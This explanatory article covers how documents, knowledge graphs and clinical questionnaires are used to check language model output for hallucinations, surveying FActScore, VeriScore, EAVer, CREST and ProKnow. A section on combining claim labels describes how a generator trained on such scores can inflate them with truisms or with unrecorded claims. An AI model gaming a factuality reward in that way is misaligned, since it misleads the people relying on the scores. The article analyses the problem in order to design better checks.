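# Knowledge sources as judges of language model output

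## What does it mean for a knowledge source to judge a model's text?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), selects a token, appends it and repeats. Training adjusts these probabilities to resemble those of a very large body of human writing. Facts influence the output only through these probabilities, and no step checks the finished sentence against a record of facts.

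Developers can add that step from outside. They pair the model, called the *generator*, with a *knowledge source*, which is a body of information such as a document collection, a database or a clinical guideline. Another program compares the generator's text with the source. Depending on the result, the reader gets the original text, a corrected version or no text. Developers can also use the result to train the generator.

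Suppose someone asks a language model about Marie Curie and it writes, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes, taught at Oxford and disliked coffee." The birthplace, year and prizes are right. Oxford is wrong, since Curie taught in Paris. Suppose also that the knowledge source, such as an encyclopedia article on Curie, does not mention coffee. The sentence is equally fluent throughout, so a reader who does not already know Curie's life cannot tell from the prose where it goes wrong.

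### Why fluent text can be unsupported

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors of this kind would arise even if the training text contained none. In the first stage of training, a model learns to approximate the distribution of its training text. Models learn spelling well because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. If someone's birthday appears once in the training text, or never, the model has some 365 plausible dates and little reason to prefer the right one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if the date was known, and got three different wrong dates.

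Their proof compares writing with a simpler task: to decide whether a plausible statement is valid or an error. Half the test statements are valid text and half are random errors. The model itself serves as the classifier, and a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors and |V| the number of plausible valid statements. Then

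generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration and is small after the first stage of training. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because each correct date has 364 incorrect alternatives. The model's error rate in writing is therefore at least about twice its error rate in classifying. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The argument does not depend on the model writing one word at a time, so that procedure is not the cause of the errors.

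The inequality also matters for judges. Although judging a statement is in one sense easier than writing it, a second model trained only on the same text has no pattern for birthdays either, so it needs access to a record of the birth to judge whether a stated birthday is correct.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but often does not. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two further explanations of hallucination besides this statistical one. The first is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. The second is that training on human ratings favours agreeable answers because raters prefer them.

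The strongest current models still guess. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. At its highest setting, it answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores refusals, so the model answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of those it fails to get right. The questions are hard, since the firm removed those that models had saturated, and the share of wrong answers is presumably lower in ordinary use.

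### Grounded is not the same as true

A claim is *grounded* when a stated knowledge source supports it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a test that a person can apply. A sentence *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if an ordinary hearer would agree to "According to P, s". The sentence must make sense on its own once the reader knows the date of writing, and the passage comes from some larger collection. In the paper's example, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth as February 1943 and the release of the album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968. The claim that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes, although the reader has to subtract to see it. The collection can be a set of web pages or a knowledge graph, which is a database that stores facts as links between things.

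Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not judge whether the text is true. They point out that this would also require assessing the quality of the source. A perfect score on their test means that the text agrees with *P*, whether or not *P* is reliable.

A source can support a false statement and contradict a true one. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data ends in September 2023. Someone asks it in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers with the Tokyo Games of 2021, which is false but consistent with its training data. In a companion example, the prompt contains a document that gives an absurd location for the 2024 Games, and the user asks where they took place *according to the document*. The model answers Paris, which is true but contradicts the document. *HalluLens* counts the Paris answer as a hallucination and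 the Tokyo answer as a failure of factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction, judging factuality against an outside authority and hallucination against the evidence that the model should have used.

In law, the gap between matching a source and being correct can do real damage. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked Lexis+ AI, a commercial research tool, a question about abortion law. It answered with the "undue burden" standard of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which is real, still stands and describes *Casey*. A checker that compared the answer with *Reynolds* alone could easily have passed it. Magesh and colleagues call an answer "grounded" only if it validly refers to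 law that governs the question, which is stricter than the usual sense in computer science, and they score correctness separately. They also describe the reverse failure, in which a true statement about the constitutional right to same-sex marriage is paired with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, an unrelated case.

Researchers also distinguish between contradicting a given text and going beyond it. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) illustrate this with the authorship of *Pride and Prejudice*. If the source names Jane Austen and the model answers Charles Dickens, the error is *intrinsic* because it conflicts with the source. If the model answers Jane Austen and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which the source doesn't mention, the addition is *extrinsic* and may well be true. In the Curie sentence, Oxford is intrinsic because it conflicts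 with the article's account of a career in Paris, while coffee is extrinsic because the article doesn't mention it.

The vocabulary is not settled. Bang and colleagues call a statement that the prompt neither supports nor refutes an extrinsic hallucination only if it is also inconsistent with the model's training data. Developers seldom publish that data, so Bang and colleagues take the *HalluLens* questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have learned from it. The test of consistency with training thus becomes a comparison with an outside source. In the broad sense, a hallucination is any statement by a model that its input, its source or the facts do not support, and the Oxford and coffee examples both qualify.

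### The same article as input and as judge

The article on Curie can enter the process at two points. The first is before the generator writes, when a program can place the article in the prompt. This is knowledge as *input*. If the source is large, the program first searches it for relevant passages. This search is called retrieval, and the whole arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation. Magesh and colleagues illustrate it with the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*. Without retrieval, the model has to produce the year from what it learned in training. With retrieval, a search program finds the case in a legal database, and the model receives the entry along with the question.

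Giving a model a database to consult helps, but it does not check the model's answer. In early 2024 Magesh and colleagues ran about 200 legal queries through three commercial tools that worked this way. The tools did better than GPT-4 without a database but still hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the queries, although their vendors had advertised them as avoiding or eliminating hallucinations.

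Newer models have the same weakness. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gave fifteen models documents of up to 32,000 tokens, a request about each document and an instruction to use nothing else. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 74.2%, and the later Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%. A response fails if it contains a single unsupported claim, however long it is, or if it evades the request. For example, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is grounded in a financial report but useless to someone who asked why revenue fell. The models would score higher if each claim were counted separately. Still, every prompt contained the right document, and every model failed to give a fully grounded and useful response in at least a quarter of cases.

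The second point of entry is after the generator has written a draft, when a program compares the draft with the article. Here knowledge serves as an *evaluator*, which requires four parts.

The knowledge source determines what counts as support. It can be an article, a knowledge graph, a questionnaire that clinicians use to screen patients, or a set of formal rules. The *checker* is the program or model that compares the text with the source. Many checkers first split the text into atomic claims, which are statements small enough to be supported or unsupported as a whole. The Curie sentence contains five, about Warsaw, 1867, the prizes, Oxford and coffee. The checker then produces a *verdict*, which may be a label for each claim, a score for the whole text, a written criticism or a proof of error. In the Curie example, the claims about Warsaw, 1867 and the prizes would be labeled "supported",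 the one about Oxford "contradicted", and the one about coffee "not found".

The last part is how the verdict affects the generator or its text. A program can ask for several drafts and keep the one with the best score. It can also return the criticism to the generator and request a revision, or withhold the answer. Developers can also convert the verdict into a *reward*, a number that training pushes the generator to increase. This choice matters especially for the coffee claim. Given the same source, checker and verdict, a strict system would delete the claim and a lenient one would let it through.

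If the verdict has no route back to the text, the comparison only measures the response. For example, the FACTS test puts each document in the prompt, then has two other language models compare the response with that document. Their verdicts go on a leaderboard, and the response stays as the model wrote it.

One system can also combine the two uses. A checker, human or automated, compares an existing draft with the source and writes a criticism of the draft. The generator then receives that criticism in a new prompt, as input like any other. Because the comparison takes place outside the generator, its result does not depend on whether the generator made good use of the passages in its prompt. It does depend on the checker, which is often a language model too and makes mistakes.

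### The CREST proposal

Gaur and Sheth (2023) propose the idea as a general principle in *Building Trustworthy NeuroSymbolic AI Systems*. Their framework, CREST, stands for consistency, reliability, explainability, safety and trust. It is "neurosymbolic" because it combines neural networks, such as language models, with explicit knowledge in the form of graphs, rules and procedures.

Gaur and Sheth propose "utilizing procedural or external knowledge as an evaluator guiding LLM-generated content" to keep false or irrelevant explanations out of a model's output. Procedural knowledge means the ordered steps that experts follow, such as the PHQ-9, a nine-question screening form for depression. They consider this approach "more robust" than ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and Wikipedia searches. They object that ReAct relies on prompting, which steers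 the model only through the text it receives. To show that instructions are fragile, they report a small trial with GPT-3.5 Turbo in which they kept the instruction fixed, rephrased a question from a user with panic attacks, and got an unsafe answer in 6 of 20 runs. They did not test ReAct itself, so "more robust" is their judgement rather than a measured result.

The proposed remedy pairs a generator with a "knowledge-powered evaluator" that speeds up or slows down the generator's training, depending on whether the output meets the evaluator's standard. In one version, the evaluator is a language model that has learned from knowledge graphs, whose entries each consist of a subject, a predicate and an object. Text that it classifies as logically wrong receives a negative reward, even if the wording closely resembles the reference answer. This is sensible because similarly worded phrases,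 such as "taught at Oxford" and "taught in Paris", can make different claims.

Gaur and Sheth give the example of a user who wants to relax at the weekend but has trouble concentrating on the newspaper or the television, and asks for advice. Without an evaluator, they suggest, a model would offer stock tips such as practising mindfulness, limiting distractions and breaking tasks into smaller chunks. With one, the system would connect poor concentration with a possible sleep problem and ask whether the user sleeps badly at night, how long they sleep at weekends and whether they feel drowsy during the day. The stock tips are not false, and a check for factual support alone would let them pass. The evaluator in this example judges whether the reply pursues what a clinician would want to know, which requires a knowledge source to provide much more than a list of facts. However, the exchange is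 imagined, and Gaur and Sheth do not explain how the evaluator gets from concentration to sleep.

CREST is largely a proposal, and its tests used models from 2023 or earlier. The one direct trial, which Gaur and Sheth call preliminary, used PRIMATE, a collection of Reddit posts labeled for whether each post answers each PHQ-9 question. A combination of Flan T5-XL and T5-XL with added knowledge beat a prompted GPT-3.5 by 6% on agreement with those labels. It also beat GPT-3.5 by 21% on BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity, which compared the questions the models generated with the PHQ-9's own. The two sides differed in their underlying models as well as in their use of knowledge, so the gain cannot be credited to the evaluator alone. The 21% gain is less surprising than the 6% gain, because a system guided by the PHQ-9 ought to produce questions that resemble it.

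The labels are open to doubt. In *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why*, Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias (2024) had a mental health professional reread 170 PRIMATE posts for one symptom, loss of interest or pleasure. Among the posts that PRIMATE marks as showing the symptom, the professional found any mention of it in only 27% and clear evidence in 9%. The sample leans towards difficult cases because it contains only posts on which a small classifier had made at least one mistake, and only one person relabelled them. The labels for the other eight symptoms may be more accurate. But a 6% gain in agreement with labels of this quality is weak evidence that the system had become better at recognising depression.

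## How is a text checked against documents and knowledge graphs?

Most checkers split the draft into atomic claims, reword each claim so that it makes sense alone, retrieve relevant passages, label each claim by whether the passages support it, and combine the labels into a verdict.

### From one sentence to five labels

A language model usually splits the text into claims, such as the five in the Curie sentence, guided by a few worked examples in its prompt. Whole sentences are too coarse to check because one sentence can contain both true and false claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues found in *FActScore* (2023) that the average sentence in ChatGPT's biographies held 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones.

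The second step replaces pronouns with names, because a search program can do little with "she taught at Oxford". Early systems often skipped this. The FActScore program, for example, extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of Lanny Flaherty, as Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE*. Newer procedures do more. The one in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) resolves pronouns and incomplete names, restores relations of time, cause and comparison that the split removed, adds missing context, and checks that the result is objectively verifiable. Extraction of this kind is now fairly dependable on fact-dense text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the original response and 13 that made no sense out of context.

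In the third step, the program often uses the claim itself as the search query. It sends the claim to a search engine or compares it with stored passages, and keeps the closest matches.

The fourth step tests *entailment*, which is whether the passage, if true, would make the claim true. If it would not, the checker still has to distinguish a contradicted claim from one that is not found. Some systems use a small model trained for this task. Others give a large language model the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?", and compare the probabilities it assigns to the two answers. Min and colleagues measured how much the passages matter. Human annotators found that Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims in biographies written by InstructGPT, an OpenAI model. ChatGPT classified 82.1% of the same claims as supported when it judged them from memory, and 47.6% when the prompt included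 Wikipedia passages.

Splitting also has drawbacks. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) shows that the same biographies receive different scores when different programs split them. For short claims, it can be better not to split. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) gave a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters a set of short claims and the evidence for each. The model reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 87.6 out of 100 when it judged the claims whole, and 83.5 with the best of three splitting methods. A single overly strict label on a part makes the whole claim fail, as does a single splitting error. With a larger model, the gap shrank to 0.3 points. Because the test supplied the evidence, it could not show whether narrow claims make better search queries, which is one of the reasons to split.

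### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore gave the procedure its standard form in 2023. For a text *y* and a knowledge source *C*,

FActScore(y) = (atomic claims in y that C supports) / (all atomic claims in y)

A model's score is the average over the prompts it answers, so refusals do not count against it. The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether *C* supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that *C* does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they nearly meet these conditions. On biographies of 183 people, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure.

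SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. It also added two steps after extraction, in which a language model rewrites vague references and then decides whether each claim is relevant enough to check. Song and colleagues credit SAFE with aiming at a wider range of text than biographies, but find that it still extracts nearly everything, including "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". It split one statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, the first of which was that Longwood House is a place. The relevance check also discarded some claims that a search could have settled.

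VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with any details of time and place a reader needs to identify it. The extractor processes the response one sentence at a time, using up to three sentences before and one after to resolve pronouns. Advice, opinion and fiction should produce no claims, and they produce almost none. The extractor found 0.03 claims per sentence in short stories, compared with about two in biographies. When three annotators compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's, they preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements.

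VeriScore also borrows from SAFE a measure that penalises answers for being too short. If a response contains *n* claims, of which the evidence supports *S*, then

P = S/n, R = min(S/K, 1), F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

and the score is 0 when *S* is 0. *K* is the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that the tested models produced for that type of question. With *K* = 10, the Curie sentence has P = 0.6 and R = 0.3, for a score of 0.40. An answer that gave only her birthplace would have perfect precision and a score of 0.18. The drawback is that *K* depends on how talkative the other models are, so a short answer to a short question can lose points for no good reason. VeriScore is still in use; *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5 as the judge.

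### Three ways to combine the labels

The encyclopedia article supports three of the five Curie claims, contradicts the one about Oxford and does not mention coffee. FActScore uses the share of claims supported, which is 3/5. The share not contradicted is 4/5. Under an all-or-nothing rule, which passes a text only if the source supports every claim, the sentence gets 0.

If developers use one of these rules to reward or select a generator, it will tend to produce whatever raises its score. Small changes to the sentence show what kind of text each rule favours.

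| Version of the sentence | Share supported | Share not contradicted | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 3/5 | 4/5 | 0 |
| Oxford deleted | 3/4 | 4/4 | 0 |
| Oxford and coffee deleted | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1 |
| Only the birthplace kept | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1 |
| Five truisms added ("Curie was a person") | 8/10 | 9/10 | 0 |
| Five unrecorded habits added | 3/10 | 9/10 | 0 |

The share of supported claims rises when the generator deletes doubtful claims, as intended, but also when it adds padding. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden can get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text easily scored above 80%.

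Their remedy filters the claims before counting them. It drops any claim that another selected claim already entails, so "won a Nobel Prize" and "won two Nobel Prizes" cannot both count. It also weights each claim by how surprising it is, using −log P(claim | truisms about the topic). "Curie was a person" follows from the truisms, so its probability is close to 1 and its weight is close to 0. Some other researchers use the filter. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), for example, apply it whenever they compute FActScore in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*.

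Counting every claim that the source does not contradict as correct is far too lenient for most purposes. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against Google results, the results supported 55%, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the rest. These claims would score 97% under the lenient rule, but 55% if only supported claims counted. A generator can score very well under the lenient rule by writing things that nobody has recorded. Song and colleagues prevent this by merging "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into a single "unsupported" label, but that label also covers true statements for which the search missed the evidence.

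The all-or-nothing rule suits cases where any error is serious, such as a drug dose, but it is harsh on long texts. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 claims each. If every claim had a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, only about half of the biographies would pass. The rule also fails a text with one unsupported claim just as it fails a text with thirty, and the easiest way to satisfy it is to write very little. This is why the FACTS test also fails responses that evade the request.

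*CREDENCE* (2026) describes a variant that keeps "refuted" and "unknown" as separate labels. A text is refuted if any part is refuted, and unknown if no part is refuted but at least one is unknown. The Curie sentence would be labelled refuted, or unknown if the part about Oxford were deleted. This is more useful than giving both versions a zero, because the reader then knows whether to correct the text or search again.

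### Looking claims up in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a *triple* of subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw). Wikidata, the graph that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, also allows *qualifiers*, which attach a date or other condition to a triple.

To check a sentence against a graph, a program must first convert it into the graph's form, which is triples of subject, relation and object. In *Wikontic* (2025), a system for building graphs from text, a language model proposes candidate triples and then identifies the types of the subject and object, such as person and university. Next it picks a relation that Wikidata's rules permit between these types, so "taught at" might become "employer". Last, it replaces the names in the text with standard ones. A checker can then look up the subject and relation in the graph and compare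 the object listed there with the one in the sentence.

The birthplace, Warsaw, matches the graph directly. The birth year, 1867, also matches if the program compares only the year of the full date. "Two Nobel Prizes" is harder to check because no single triple contains the total, so the program has to count the awards. The Oxford claim shows how checking against a graph differs from checking against an article. A person has one birthplace, so a different birthplace in the graph refutes a claim. But a person can have many employers, so a graph that lists Paris alone refutes the Oxford claim only if the program assumes that the list is complete.

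Once both sides are triples, the comparison is exact and needs no judgement about what a passage implies. The errors move into the translation:

- The program can choose the wrong entity. "Curie taught in Paris" is true of Marie and also of Pierre.
- It can choose the wrong relation, or an empty one. The extraction prompt in *GraphCheck* (2025) tells the model to write "related to" or "associated with" when it finds no explicit relation. A triple that says only that Curie is associated with Oxford could pass on the strength of an honorary degree or a single lecture.
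- It can lose a condition. Liu and colleagues use the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." RefChecker, an earlier checker based on triples, extracts (France, has population of, 64.5 million) and puts the year and the exclusion into separate triples. The first triple on its own might fail against a source that counts the overseas departments.

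These losses are larger for more complex text. Two language models checked whether RefChecker's triples followed from the original text. About 99% of the triples from biographies passed, compared with 91% to 93% of those from answers on subjects such as psychology and virology.

TriQua keeps the conditions by attaching them to the triple as qualifiers, as Wikidata does, and scores each part separately. If the year in the French sentence is wrong, TriQua counts two of three parts as right, whereas VeriScore rejects the whole claim. On ChatGPT's biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by about 0.08 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a small improvement over RefChecker and VeriScore, whose scores differed by 0.085 to 0.10. TriQua compares its triples with passages of text rather than a graph, so this result doesn't measure how well graph lookup works.

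### Training one model to do the whole check

In most of these systems, a programmer fixes the order of the steps and writes a separate prompt for each. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a single model to run the entire check. The model reads a question and a response, lists the claims, and marks each with the entity it concerns and a confidence level of high, medium or low. Claims about the same entity form a group. If the model is highly confident about every claim in a group, it labels them without searching. Otherwise it writes a search query, which a program runs. The model then summarizes the results in a short memo, which stays in its context so that it can use the same evidence for later claims. All five Curie claims would form one group, and if the model doubted only the claim about coffee, it would still search for evidence on the group.

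Claude Opus 4.8, which was given the correct labels, wrote complete training demonstrations with live searches, and 1,447 of them passed quality checks. Smaller models then learned to imitate these demonstrations without seeing the labels in advance. An optional second stage trains the models on 794 pairs of transcripts that differ only in the words "supported" and "unsupported", which changes their verdicts but not their search behaviour.

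The table compares EAVer, built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, with other checkers on two collections of labelled claims. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two labels, so a checker cannot do well by always choosing the more common label. *False support* is the share of unsupported claims that the checker marks as supported. FIRE is a 2025 method that keeps searching until it can decide a claim, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) fine-tunes one model to extract and judge claims together after a separate search.

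| Checker | Macro-F1, VeriFastScore data | False support | Macro-F1, FaStFact-Bench | False support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, no search | 49.5 | 89.2% | 54.3 | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 65.1 | 68.8% | 72.2 | 42.1% |
| FActScore | 64.8 | 56.6% | 64.6 | 47.4% |
| SAFE | 63.4 | 64.0% | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 63.4 | 55.5% | 60.9 | 50.3% |
| FIRE | 63.4 | 64.0% | 69.3 | 48.1% |
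| VeriFastScore | 70.6 | 38.3% | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| EAVer | 73.4 | 41.6% | 74.1 | 35.9% |

The false-support columns matter most to users of such a judge. Untrained Qwen3-8B passes nearly nine in ten unsupported claims, little better than a program that always answers "supported". Min and colleagues had noticed the same bias in ChatGPT, whose errors were mostly unsupported claims that it accepted. Search helps, but FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FIRE, all running on GPT-4.1, still pass between 47% and 66% of unsupported claims. Training reduces false support more, although EAVer still passes over a third. The optional second stage lowered the rate further, from 38.5% to 34.2% in a version built on Qwen2.5-7B.

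EAVer's lead deserves some caution. The labels in the VeriFastScore data come from VeriScore, not from people. When rerun on GPT-4.1, VeriScore scored only 63.4 against these labels, which suggests that they are noisy. People labelled FaStFact-Bench, so its results are more reliable. On that benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 came within two points of EAVer without any search.

The confidence rule creates a different problem because EAVer judges high-confidence groups of claims from the model's memory, without consulting the source. On the VeriFastScore data, it judged about 85% of high-confidence claims correctly, compared with 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence ones. Zheng and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy in the middle group to vague searches for half-familiar facts, whereas obscure names lead to precise searches. The rule reduces searches to about three per response,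 compared with nearly sixteen for VeriFastScore, but it can miss false claims in which the model has high confidence, which an outside source is supposed to catch.

### When true claims add up to a false account

All these scores rest on the assumption that a text is accurate if each of its claims is. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives a counterexample. Asked for a biography of Dick Hanley, a Llama model wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but the Dick Hanley born in 1936 was a swimmer, and the one who died in 1970 worked in American football. The biography has a FActScore of 100% even though it combines two different people.

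Chiang and Lee's corrected measure, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia page that best fits the group, and checks the group against that page alone. When human annotators applied it to biographies for names that several people share, two open models scored 8% to 16% lower than they did on FActScore.

The order of events can mislead in the same way. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces a test called MontageLie, built from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new account in which the events happened in the shuffled order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. The shuffled version puts the outing first,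 so it seems to have provoked the violence. Human readers checked 200 of the distorted accounts and found that almost all kept the events intact while changing the meaning.

The test asks whether an evaluator scores the faithful summary above the distorted one. A score of 50 equals guessing. FActScore got 50.5. GPT-4o-mini, given the source and the whole summary at once, got 64.2. Zheng, Lapata and Pan then added a check on sequence. Their DoveScore separates events from timeless descriptions and computes

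α × (share of events supported) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions supported)

where α is the proportion of claims that are events, and the order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. If half the claims are events, the source supports every claim, and six of ten event pairs are reversed, the text scores 0.7 where FActScore would give it 1. DoveScore reached 65.3, far above FActScore but only a point above simply reading the whole text. On the most lightly shuffled accounts it managed 57.9. These results come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Among the Qwen3 models that read whole texts, scores rose from 50.9 at 1.7 billion parameters to 63.5 at 32 billion, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

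Claim-by-claim checking could still catch errors like those in MontageLie if the splitter wrote down claims such as "The outing came before the violence," which is false. Restoring relations of time and cause during extraction is meant to give the checker such claims to test. But these claims are long, and sources seldom address them directly. Song and colleagues discuss the statement that Chuck Norris's 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A search can confirm the victory and the reputation without confirming that one solidified the other, and checks of such claims are often inconclusive.

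A stricter defence accepts a conclusion only if it follows necessarily from a single accurate statement. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) uses this rule in a monitor for models that read feeds of true but misleading posts. The rule would also reject many sound conclusions that people reach by combining two facts.

Omission is harder to deal with, because there is no false claim to extract. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that says she lost her place in the succession and lived with the humiliation of being declared illegitimate, but never explains how she regained her place and became queen. Every claim in it can be true. *Beware of deception* (2023) calls a statement a half-truth if it is partly true but intentionally leaves out details that would change its meaning. Its example is a report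 that said electronic gadgets would be mandatory for a census but didn't mention that the government would supply them. *RCMN* (2026) finds that models have particular trouble identifying how a message misleads when the answer depends on something the message leaves out.

F1@K does not solve this, since it counts an answer's supported claims and treats any ten as equal to any other ten. VeriFact, a method from 2025, instead compares the answer with a list of reference facts compiled by people and language models. The list could include Mary's return to the succession, in which case the biography would score lower for omitting it. But someone has to decide which facts belong on the list, and Liu and colleagues left recall out of TriQua because they considered that choice too subjective.

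## How can a professional procedure serve as the judge?

Omissions are hard for a fact checker to catch because someone must first decide what a complete answer contains. Some professions already have procedures that define this. Clinicians, for example, use questionnaires and guidelines that set out what to ask, in what order, and what must happen before treatment starts. A checker can compare a model's output with such a procedure to judge whether the model said or asked the right thing at the right moment, as well as whether its statements are true.

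*ProKnow* (Roy, Rawte and colleagues, 2023) gave a model the words of a patient who takes little interest or pleasure in anything. One of the model's three preferred replies was "Did you check your dopamine?" FActScore would find no claim in this reply to check, but the question is still useless, since patients cannot check their dopamine at home and the answer would not help a clinician.

*Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (Zhi, Zhao et al., 2025) treats a clinical conversation as a series of decisions about a patient whose true condition nobody can observe directly. On this view, the answer to a good question narrows down what the condition could be. An encyclopedia article on depression does not usually identify such questions.

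### What a procedure adds to a store of facts

*Process Knowledge-Infused AI* (Sheth, Gaur and colleagues, 2022) defines *process knowledge* as "an ordered set of information that maps to evidence-based guidelines" or to the categories in which experts think. The order is important. A knowledge graph can record that insomnia is a symptom of depression, but not that a clinician should ask about the symptom before its cause. A lexicon, which is a list of terms, has even less structure. An ontology adds classes and constraints to a graph, and it can enforce an order if its designers include one.

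Most of the examples come from two short questionnaires, the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety. *Short-Term Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Patients with Alzheimer’s Disease* explains that people filling in the PHQ-9 report how often over the last two weeks they have had each of nine problems, such as "little interest or pleasure in doing things". Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total ranges from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 has seven items, including nervousness and worry that the person cannot control.

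Sheth and colleagues call the GAD-7 flat because it lists items without branches, unlike the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which works like a flow chart. For flat forms, rules about follow-up questions set the order. If the patient says yes to an item, the chatbot should ask how often it happens, then about causes, and then about remedies. A chatbot that discusses remedies before it knows whether the patient has the problem breaks the procedure, even if each question is reasonable on its own.

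The idea also applies outside medicine. In an example about cooking for people with diabetes, Sheth and colleagues point out that potatoes, oil and salt all meet the dietary guideline, but deep-frying produces fats that everyone should limit. A program that checked each ingredient separately would therefore approve french fries.

A model can also follow a procedure perfectly and reach the wrong conclusion. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites a pooled analysis of 42 studies and 44,503 people that compared the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire with clinical interviews. At the best cut-off, a score of 10, the questionnaire detected 85% of people with depression and correctly cleared 85% of those without it. Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 have depression. The questionnaire would flag 85 of them and 135 of the other 900, so fewer than two in five of those flagged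 would be depressed. A chatbot that administers the PHQ-9 correctly will have the same error rate.

### How psychiatrists built the ProKnow data

ProKnow is an attempt to turn the two questionnaires into something a program can use to judge a model's questions. The journal version, by Roy, Gaur and colleagues (2023), describes the data most fully. Each entry is a triplet ⟨*x*, **Y**, **P**⟩, in which *x* is an item from the PHQ-9 or GAD-7, **Y** is a set of questions that elaborate on it, and **P** gives each of those questions a tag and a rank. For the GAD-7 item on nervousness, the rank 1 question asks whether the person feels this way and has the tag "yes/no". Rank 2 concerns degree or frequency, rank 3 causes, rank 4 remedies the person has tried, and rank 5 any other symptoms or information. (In the published data these are called paraphrases of the item, but most of them ask something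 new.)

The raw material came from search engines, which show users a list of related questions that other people ask. The researchers collected 120 such questions for each of the 16 items, or 1,920 in all. Students with experience in mental health research reduced them to about 640. One senior psychiatrist and two residents then judged whether each question was relevant and where it belonged in the order. (The preprint mentions two senior psychiatrists instead of one.)

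On the first attempt, the senior psychiatrist's agreement with the two residents was 0.72 and 0.713 on relevance, and 0.68 and 0.667 on order, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Roy and colleagues judged this to be below the level that mental health professionals accept, so the senior psychiatrist wrote a guideline based on the SCID, a structured interview for diagnosing mental disorders. The students searched again with this extra context, and agreement on the new set of 640 questions rose to 0.805 and 0.811 for relevance, and to 0.733 and 0.748 for order.

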